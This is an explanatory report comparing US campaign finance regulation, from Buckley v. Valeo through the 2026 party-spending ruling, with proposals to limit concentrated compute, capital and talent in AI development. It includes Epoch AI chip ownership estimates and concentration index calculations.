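# Campaign finance regulation and proposals to limit concentrated resources in AI development

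## What do campaign finance rules and limits on AI resources have in common?

Campaign finance law governs who may give money to election campaigns, how much they may give or spend, and what they must report. The modern US federal system began with the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 and its amendments, which created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to administer the rules. According to *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), a paper on how to pay for things that benefit everyone, the system tries to balance transparency and equity with freedom of expression.

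Rules on AI resources are much newer than campaign finance rules, and most exist only as proposals. These resources are the computing power (compute), capital and skilled researchers a company needs to build and run advanced AI. A few companies hold a large share of them.

Supporters of both sets of rules worry that private wealth can become power over decisions that belong to everyone. A rich donor may gain a hold over a legislator, and a company with enough of the world's compute can decide which AI systems exist, who may use them and at what price.

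### How money enters a US campaign

The simplest route is a contribution, meaning money or services given to a candidate, party or political committee. Federal law caps contributions. In the cycle that ended in November 2026, a donor could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, and could give a national party committee $44,300 a year (Stoetzer, 2025, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*). A party committee may also keep separate accounts for its convention, its headquarters buildings, and recounts and other legal proceedings. Each account could take $132,900 a year from one donor, which brought the donor's yearly limit to $443,000 for a committee with all three.

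Independent expenditures have no limit. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines them as spending on a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, by someone who has not consulted or cooperated with that candidate or a party. If they do work together, the message becomes a coordinated communication and counts as a contribution, which is capped. The FEC's test for coordination has three parts: someone other than the campaign pays; the message meets a content standard, such as express support for a candidate; and the payer and the campaign have interacted in one of several listed ways, such as a request or a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans, even if they made no agreement.

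If a donor talks to a candidate's campaign manager about where the campaign is short of advertising and then buys $1 million of advertising there, the purchase counts as a contribution nearly three hundred times the legal limit. The same purchase would be legal if the donor had not talked to the manager first.

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on what parties could spend together with their candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The caps on what donors may give to candidates and parties remain.

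Much of the money passes through political action committees, or PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*, a guide from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, describes the main kinds. A traditional PAC may accept up to $5,000 a year from an individual and generally nothing from the treasury of a company or union. Once it has enough donors and has supported enough candidates, it may give each candidate $5,000 per election, with no limit on its total giving. A super PAC may not give to candidates or parties. It makes only independent expenditures, so it may accept contributions of any size, including from companies and unions, though not from federal contractors or foreign nationals. The FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs* adds the hybrid PAC, which gives to candidates from one bank account and makes independent expenditures from another.

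Super PACs must report their donors, but certain nonprofits that are tax-exempt under sections 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) of the tax code do not have to. These nonprofits may accept unlimited gifts and may spend on elections as long as that is not their primary purpose, which many people take to mean less than half of their spending. They may also give to super PACs, and critics call this "dark money" because the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors.

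A company with $10 million to spend on a congressional race cannot give any of it to the candidate from its own treasury, but it can give all of it to a super PAC unless it is a federal contractor. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that candidates prefer capped contributions to their campaigns, because super PAC money can pay for advertisements but cannot fund the campaign itself. But raising capped contributions takes many donors, while a single billionaire can fund a super PAC, and wealthy backers of AI companies have begun to do so.

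### How resources enter AI development

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. People supply the expertise that turns them into a working model. The paper concentrates on compute because it is the easiest of the three for a government to regulate. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply and an inspector can count. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

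Each chip is the product of several industries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the supply chain, distinguishes between logic, memory and packaging, which joins the parts into one unit. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, value one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at $30,000. Developers need many thousands of such chips, and the buildings, power and cooling to run them. *Capital and Industry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus finished in 2026 costs about $45 billion and takes one to two years to build.

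A developer without that kind of capital can rent computing capacity. The largest data centre owners, or hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and most of them sell cloud capacity to other companies. Cloud companies often also invest in the developers that rent from them. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes several such partnerships, including Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral, which came with a $16 million investment. A cloud company can be a developer's supplier, part-owner and competitor at once. Researchers tend to go where the money and computing capacity are. According to Bornstein and Bedi, nearly 70% of people who finished AI doctorates in 2023 went to private industry.

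Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how these inputs build on one another. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Campaign money accumulates less, because a campaign spends most of what it raises by election day, while a data centre remains after the model it trained is outdated.

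Companies use compute for research, training and inference, and a rule may cover one of these and miss the others. Research means running experiments to find better methods. In training, a model learns from data. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Compute is commonly measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic.

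A rough calculation shows why the distinction matters. A model performs about two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token, or fragment of text, that it handles. For a model with half a trillion parameters and an exchange of 750 tokens, that gives

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 750 ≈ 8 × 10^14 FLOP.

Bornstein and Bedi multiply this by the roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI was handling in 2025, which gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP over a year. The model size is an assumption, so the total could be far off. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's yearly inference would be about seventy times that amount, and none of it would count towards the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025)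 argues that if developers come to get their gains from other uses of compute, the law would have to count more than initial training, and expects this to be technically harder.

### Four tools and their nearest counterparts

Campaign finance law has four main tools. Each has a rough equivalent among the rules and proposals for AI.

| Tool | In US elections | Nearest AI counterpart | Status of the counterpart |
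|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Committees report donors and spending | Companies report compute and spending | Partly law in the EU; wider reporting is a proposal |
| Limits on giving | $3,500 per election to a federal candidate | Limits on investment in AI developers, or on the supply of chips and cloud capacity | Proposal for companies; law for chip exports to some countries |
| Limits on spending | None on independent spending; party limits ended in June 2026 | Compute caps | Proposal |
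| Public funding | Matching funds for some candidates | Public compute | Early programmes, mostly for research |

Disclosure is the closest match. The EU threshold gives a regulator information about a particular model, but less than a campaign report gives about a candidate's backers. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) asks for something more like a donor list, showing how much capacity each company controls, who receives it (including the company itself), and on what pricing terms.

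Limits on giving are a weaker parallel, because an investor, unlike a donor, buys a share and expects a return. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that the government could stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, or keep cloud companies out of the market for the large general-purpose models that other products build on. These proposals look more like the ban on gifts to candidates from company treasuries, which excludes a whole class of giver, than like the $3,500 limit, which caps the dollar amount. The United States already restricts the supply of advanced chips through export controls, but it does so to hold back China's AI development, not to spread compute among American companies.

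The effect of a compute cap depends on what it limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would prohibit training above a stated amount of compute, with ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Three of the four add a lower threshold above which a developer would need a licence or monitoring. Because these ceilings apply to the training of each model, a company could comply with them and still own most of the world's AI chips, much as a PAC can obey the $5,000 limit for each candidate and still give to hundreds of them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers caps on each actor instead. A FLOP cap would limit the total operations an actor may use in a given period, and a hardware cap would limit the computing capacity it may have. These are closer to a spending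 limit. However, the paper focuses on preventing dangerous systems, and a cap low enough for safety may not be the one that best divides power.

Public funding adds resources for those who have few. Matching funds top up private donations, and *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* proposes a formula that favours the number of donors over their wealth. The formula adds up the square roots of all the gifts and squares the sum, so a hundred gifts of $1 bring a candidate $10,000, while one gift of $100 brings $100. For AI, Goodman points to the National AI Research Resource, a federal effort to pool compute for science, and to New York's Empire AI. She also suggests "civic compute credits", a share of each new data centre that its owner would set aside for nonprofits, local governments and schools. These programmes have no equivalent of the small donor, whose gift decides where the matching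 money goes, so someone has to choose who gets the compute.

### Who has come near the comparison

No published work appears to compare campaign finance law with limits on AI resources at length. The closest is Schneier and Sanders's July 2026 essay, *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*. They call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society, and note that PACs linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions in a New York congressional primary. They propose remedies from both fields: public financing of elections, state regulation, a tax on AI computation, and publicly controlled AI systems.

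Their argument, however, is about cause and effect: AI makes companies rich, and the companies use the money to get their way in politics. If they are right, that is a reason to reform campaign finance and perhaps to tax AI companies, but it doesn't show that a rule designed for donations would work on chips. Schneier and Sanders also think demand for large data centres may fall as developers make models small enough to run on people's own devices, which is a reason to doubt that compute is the right target.

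Bornstein and Bedi borrow from another field, emissions trading, in which a government issues a limited number of allowances to pollute and companies trade them. They would apply this to the compute that companies use for inference, so that efficient small firms could earn money from trading. How much this would reduce concentration depends on how the allowances are distributed. In one common method, grandfathering, each company receives allowances for a fixed fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 0.9, a company that used 100 units gets 90 and a company that used 10 gets 9, so the larger company still has ten times as many. Benchmarking, the more common method, sets an efficiency standard but doesn't limit the growth of output.

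Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, draws on oil futures and government auctions of radio spectrum. Salmon's aim is to attract more investment, which is nearly the opposite of limiting resources. Goodman's models are cable television and public broadcasting. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) draws on labour law to address the concern that AI will reward whoever pools the most capital.

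*Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, comes close to this comparison in its legal argument, though it doesn't mention campaign finance. It discusses a hypothetical government ban on AI models above a certain size. Supporters would say that the ban regulates computation, not expression. Opponents could answer that people use these models to produce text, images and music, so capping computation also caps what they can express. American courts have heard much the same dispute about campaign money, where a limit on spending also limits the messages it buys.

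Campaign finance regulation has a long record, which these other models mostly lack, of attempts to keep private resources from becoming political power, against opponents with the means and the legal rights to resist. Some lessons from that record may carry over to AI, while others depend on features that only elections have. An election ends on a fixed day, each voter has one vote, and the winner takes an office whose decisions a donor might try to buy. The use of compute has no fixed end date and no single recipient. The same chips can serve a hospital one week and a weapons laboratory the next, so limiting them may also prevent useful work. Lessons that rest on the equality of voters or the danger of bribery would need a new argument before they applied to AI, while lessons about how wealthy organisations behave when the law limits a single route to power might need less further argument.

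## How concentrated are the compute, money and talent behind AI?

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own or use, so most figures on the concentration of compute are estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. It estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

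### Who owns the chips

Google is the largest owner of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Most of that capacity is in TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

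These figures use a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance depends on the task, so two companies with the same total may get different amounts of work from their chips.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by dividing chipmakers' sales among buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half is split. Epoch AI then checks the split against each buyer's capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google. Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025,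 so the later shares involve some extrapolation. One Epoch AI newsletter said the hyperscalers' share rose from about 60% to about two-thirds, which is a few points below the other figures but shows the same upward trend.

The totals leave out chips smuggled into China and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, but closing the gap with the American hyperscalers would take millions.

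### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use, because they also need chips to recommend content and choose advertisements, and Google rents many to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates chip use separately from ownership. These are its latest figures, for December 2025.

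| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from these figures and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the going rental price of a chip, is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first.

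Anthropic's figure is less reliable, because it depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratories and other uses.

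Together the five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the about 16 million running if installation takes three months, or 51% of the 12 million running if it takes six. The remaining chips probably run smaller developers' models, openly released models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

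That share may grow quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. The example illustrates compound growth and is not a forecast. Once the two companies held most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if the whole industry added capacity much faster.

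A developer that rents compute does not control the supply. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could learn about Anthropic's business from its orders. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide and manage the data centres and Anthropic leases the compute for $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will have more say over these sites, but it will still be renting.

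### Measuring concentration with the HHI

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If the five developers in the table were the whole market, the index would be

28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220.

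An index of 2,220 means this market is about as concentrated as one with four or five equal-sized companies (10,000 / 2,220 = 4.5). Across the 90% ranges of the estimates, the index could be as low as 2,060 or as high as 2,810, but it stays above the 1,800 threshold.

The choice of market matters much more. OpenAI's share falls from 28% to 11% when measured against the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and the five developers contribute only about 325 points. Other users would raise the total, but not much above 560 if none of them was larger than SpaceXAI.

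Ownership of compute falls in between. Google has about 25% of the world's compute, Meta has roughly 10%, and the other three hyperscalers together have about 36%. If those three have equal shares, the index is about 1,150, and any other split would make it higher.

*Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 supply chain study, calculates the index for other layers of the industry. The table shows its results beside those calculated here.

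| Market | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in operation, by user | About 325–560 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | About 490 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| All AI compute, by owner | At least 1,150 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Use of frontier models, by provider | About 1,150 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
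| Compute used by five frontier developers | 2,220 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | About 10,000 | *Artificial Intelligence* |

Most proposals would regulate AI developers and cloud owners, but the near-monopolies are further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. American competition law has little reach over either company.

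Some of the low scores deserve caution. The figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Chinese models handled about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, and Chinese organisations released 48% of the frontier models in the study's 2025 sample, although Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's compute. Grouping developers by country instead of by company raises the index for model releases from about 500 to more than 5,000, because almost all the releases are American or Chinese.

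The measured concentration of the AI chip supply also depends on what is counted. *Artificial Intelligence* gives one company 86% of the supply. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or about two-thirds. The difference may come from the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. An 86% share adds about 7,400 points to the index and a 65% share about 4,200, so the market is highly concentrated either way.

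In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) measure concentration by how many business relationships each company has. They used a language model to extract investments, supply deals, partnerships and other ties from more than 13,000 public documents. Converted to the 10,000-point scale, their index is 540 for compute and hardware and 360 for models. These scores aren't comparable with the others because a small contract counts as much as a huge one, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would give higher figures. They conclude that concentration is rising because the top tenth of companies have a growing share of the ties. But the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index has also grown, which suggests that concentration is falling.

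A rental contract can change how concentrated the use of compute is without changing who owns it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI. Moving that capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures raises the five-developer index from 2,220 to about 2,360, although no chips change owner. The capacity would count only towards SpaceX's total under a limit on ownership, and only towards Anthropic's under a limit on use.

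### How much money is involved

Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US economic output. The hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even companies with large profits are looking for outside money. Google plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

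Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). In the second quarter of that year, it spent $5.6 billion on compute and had $11.6 billion in revenue. Its October prospectus listed between $542 billion and $567 billion in future commitments for compute and infrastructure. An amended version in November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

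Very little of this has gone into property that Anthropic owns. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $482 million on property and equipment, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026)). Other companies finance the buildings and chips, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, so some of their money comes back to them as payment for compute.

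OpenAI's long-term target for compute spending rose by more than 40% between February and July 2026, from the $600 billion it gave investors to $856 billion in a later presentation (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, put the reported figure at $750 billion for the period to 2030. These are projections, and OpenAI depends on outside investors to meet them. It was on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

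OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is about three times the projected cost of the 2024 federal elections. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, put that cost at about $16 billion, counting the presidential race and every congressional race. An election cycle lasts two years, and OpenAI's compute spending over 2025 and 2026 comes to about $66 billion, or four times the projected cost of the 2024 cycle.

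Campaigns spend money on persuading and organising voters, while OpenAI rents machines that serve paying customers, so the ratio between the two sums doesn't measure political influence. But politics is cheap for a company of this size. One percent of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget is $500 million, which would have covered about 3% of all spending on the 2024 federal elections.

### Where the researchers go

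Talent can't be measured in a common unit the way compute can be measured in H100-equivalents, so the evidence for its concentration is more anecdotal. High pay suggests that top researchers are scarce. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally recruited researchers and offered them enormous pay packages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. Compute also attracts researchers. Zuckerberg promised that Meta's new laboratory would have "industry-leading levels of compute".

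Large companies also hire whole teams. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that developed its own models, and paid for a licence to its technology instead of buying the company. In 2025 Meta made a $14 billion deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Both start-ups remained separate companies, so a count of companies would not show that staff had moved.

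Universities have also lost talent to industry. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2023, though that figure covers only first jobs and doesn't show how many graduates joined the five largest developers. Marciniak argues that researchers who stay at universities can still study smaller models and more efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most advanced systems. That leaves regulators with fewer independent experts to consult.

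Unlike chips, researchers can resign and take their knowledge with them. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by the end of 2025 it was using about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. Reaching that scale required billions of dollars from investors and chips from the large cloud companies, so the freedom to leave may do little to spread power unless those who leave can also get money and compute.

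## What can United States law restrict in campaign finance, and why?

The Supreme Court allows limits on campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, which is the exchange of money for an official act, or the appearance of such corruption. Congress may cap what a donor gives a candidate because a large gift could be a bribe, but it may not cap spending to stop rich people or companies from having more influence than everyone else. The worry that a few companies hold too much of the world's AI compute is closer to the concern about unequal influence, which the Court rejects as a reason for limits, than to the concern about corruption.

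### The 1974 limits and *Buckley v. Valeo*

Congress added strict limits to the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1974, after Watergate investigators uncovered apparent sales of government favours. Justice Elena Kagan describes one in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The Nixon administration had decided not to raise price supports for dairy farmers. After meeting industry leaders, President Nixon changed his mind, and he told his aides to have the dairymen reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced the increase.

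The 1974 amendments limited individuals to giving a candidate $1,000 per election and spending $1,000 a year on independent support for a candidate. They also capped each campaign's total spending and how much of their own money candidates could spend.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions and struck down the limits on spending. The justices thought that spending limits do far more damage to free speech. A contribution shows that the donor supports a candidate, and a larger one shows little more. A donor who has reached the limit can still speak, volunteer and buy advertisements. But a spending limit directly reduces how much a person can say, because nearly every way of reaching a large audience costs money. The $1,000 spending limit would have made it a crime to buy a quarter-page advertisement in a big-city newspaper.

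Contributions also carry a greater risk of corruption than independent spending. A candidate can use a contribution for anything the campaign needs, which makes it useful as a bribe. Independent spending is worth less to the candidate, who has no say in it and may even find it unhelpful. This difference disappears when the spender plans the message with the candidate, so the Court let Congress treat coordinated spending as a contribution. The Court also agreed that bribery prosecutions catch only the most blatant deals, so Congress could cap all large contributions in advance, including honest ones.

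The Court rejected supporters' argument that spending limits would make political influence more equal, calling it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some people's speech so that others could be heard better. It struck down the cap on candidates' personal spending for a similar reason, adding that candidates who pay for their own campaigns depend less on donors. Rich candidates may therefore spend unlimited amounts of their own money against opponents who have to raise money in capped amounts.

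Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Byron White both rejected the distinction between giving and spending. Burger thought that limits on either one restricted speech and would have struck down both. White would have upheld the spending limits because he thought candidates who need less money feel less pressure to sell favours. Neither view has won a majority since, and most later cases have depended on whether a rule limits giving or spending.

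### How the meaning of corruption narrowed

For a time, the Court defined corruption more broadly than bribery. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), it upheld a state ban on independent expenditures by companies. The majority reasoned that state law helps corporations build up great wealth, that this wealth does not reflect how many people share a company's political views, and that spending it on elections can distort the result. The decision is the closest the Court has come to treating concentrated wealth as a reason for a limit.

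Congress relied on a similarly broad idea in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. Donors had been giving the national parties large sums of "soft money", which escaped the federal limits because it was supposed to pay for general party work. The act banned national parties from raising soft money. It also barred companies and unions from paying, from their treasuries, for broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Court upheld both rules 5 to 4. The majority held that Congress could act against the access and undue influence that soft money bought, even without proof that anyone had traded a vote for the money.

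By 2010 the Court's membership had changed. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), five justices held that companies and unions may make unlimited independent expenditures, overruling *Austin* and part of *McConnell*. They reasoned that a speaker's wealth or corporate status does not justify limiting its speech, and that spending without a candidate's involvement does not corrupt the candidate. Justice John Paul Stevens warned in dissent that voters would increasingly believe that large spenders "call the tune".

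In March 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., extended this reasoning from spenders to their donors. It held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent expenditures cannot corrupt, the government has no anti-corruption reason to limit contributions to groups that make only such expenditures. The Supreme Court has never directly reviewed the ruling, which created the super PAC.

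*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) removed the cap on what one donor could give to all federal candidates and parties combined, which was $123,200 for the 2013–14 cycle. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may target only quid pro quo corruption, and that gratitude and access are a normal part of democratic politics. He argued that if giving nine candidates $5,200 each does not corrupt them, it is hard to see why giving a tenth candidate a smaller amount would.

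In *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), six justices struck down a federal law that barred campaigns from using more than $250,000 in post-election contributions to repay candidates' loans to their own campaigns. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Sen. Ted Cruz in campaign finance case* (2022), the majority thought the limit would discourage candidates from lending and so make it harder for newcomers to run. They also wanted evidence of actual corruption, which the government could not supply. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that these contributions are most useful as bribes because they go to the winner personally.

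### The 2026 ruling on party spending

The limits on what parties could spend together with their candidates also dated from 1974. In 2026 a national party committee could spend from $65,300 to $130,600 in coordination with a House candidate, and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million with a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The Court had upheld these limits by 5 to 4 in 2001, in a case brought against the Colorado Republican Party. The majority said that without them, a donor could get around the limit on gifts to a candidate by giving a larger sum to the party.

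In November 2022, two Republican committees sued to end the limits, along with Representative Steve Chabot and JD Vance, who was then a Senate candidate. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2024 because, according to the FEC, the Supreme Court had not overruled the Colorado decision and lower courts had to follow it. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the federal government had stopped defending the limits, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to do so. Democratic Party committees also joined the case to defend the limits.

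On June 30, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the Republicans. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, quickly dismissed most of the reasons for the limits. Congress had originally wanted to reduce wasteful campaign spending, but it has no power to decide how much political speech is too much. The limits also could not be justified as protecting candidates from their own party's influence, since persuading its candidates is part of what a party does. The Colorado decision had also mentioned donors' "undue influence", but Kavanaugh replied that *McCutcheon* and *Cruz* had ruled that reason out, leaving only the prevention of quid pro quo corruption and its appearance.

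The remaining argument was that donors would use parties to evade the limit on gifts to candidates. Kavanaugh called this argument serious, but he held that the Court, which had largely deferred to Congress's choice of remedy in 2001, must now ask whether a limit is necessary, narrowly tailored and proportionate to the danger. He thought that three other rules already addressed this danger. First, a donor may give a candidate only $3,500 per election. Second, under the earmarking rule, money that a donor gives to a party and directs to a particular candidate is treated as a gift to that candidate. Third, parties must publish the gifts they receive and the money they spend, so anyone can look for suspicious patterns online.

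Kavanaugh reasoned that a donor who gives no such instruction loses control of the money, because the party may spend it on any race. Hoping or even expecting that the money will help a certain candidate does not make it a bribe, in his view. He also noted that most states largely let parties coordinate with their nominees as much as they want, and that no evidence of this kind of corruption has emerged there.

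The majority formally overruled the Colorado decision. One of its reasons was that parties have weakened relative to outside groups, which may raise unlimited money. PACs raised over $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle, and parties raised $2.7 billion. The PAC figure includes PACs that are subject to contribution limits, so it overstates super PACs' fundraising advantage. Kagan called the argument "rich" because the Court's own rulings had led to super PACs.

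### Kagan's $551,300 cheque

Kagan's dissent follows the money through a joint fundraising committee, a body through which a candidate and several party committees raise funds together. She imagines a presidential candidate named John Smith, whose "John Smith Victory Fund" includes his own campaign, the national party and the party's committees in all 50 states. A donor can write a single cheque to the fund for the sum of all the separate limits:

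50 × $10,000 + $44,300 + $7,000 = $551,300.

The fund divides the cheque among its members, but most state parties soon send their shares to the national party, as the law allows. In October 2020 the Alaska Republican Party received nearly $2.7 million from President Trump's joint committee and transferred the same sum to the national party that day. Before the 2026 ruling, the national party could spend little of this money on the candidate's own bills. Now it can pay for all of his advertising, as well as his rent, polling and catering. In practice, this raises the donor's limit from $7,000 to $551,300, nearly 80 times as much. The limits on gifts to parties reset each January, so a donor could give up to $1,095,600 over a two-year election cycle.

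Such committees already exist. In *McCutcheon*, the majority called the idea of a $500,000 cheque to a committee made up of a candidate, a national party and most state parties "divorced from reality". Kagan answers that in 2024 Kamala Harris had a committee with 50 state parties and Donald Trump had one with 48, and that several donors gave each committee the maximum allowed for the party committees.

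The justices disagree about when a donor's gift to a party counts as evasion. Kavanaugh says it does only if the donor directs the money to a candidate. Kagan replies that a candidate could promise a subsidy to anyone who gives to the Victory Fund, and a donor could then send a cheque without any instruction. The earmarking rule would not apply, and disclosure would reveal the size of the gift but not the promise.

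Federal bribery law already forbids that deal. But *Buckley* allowed limits on gifts because bribery law is not enough by itself, and secret promises are no easier to prove when the money passes through a party. Kavanaugh's evidence from the states is also weaker than it looks, because successful bribery leaves few traces and donors have no limit to evade in states that don't cap gifts to candidates. Kagan documents the route the money takes but doesn't identify a corrupt deal that used it. The case therefore depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof, and the majority put it on the government.

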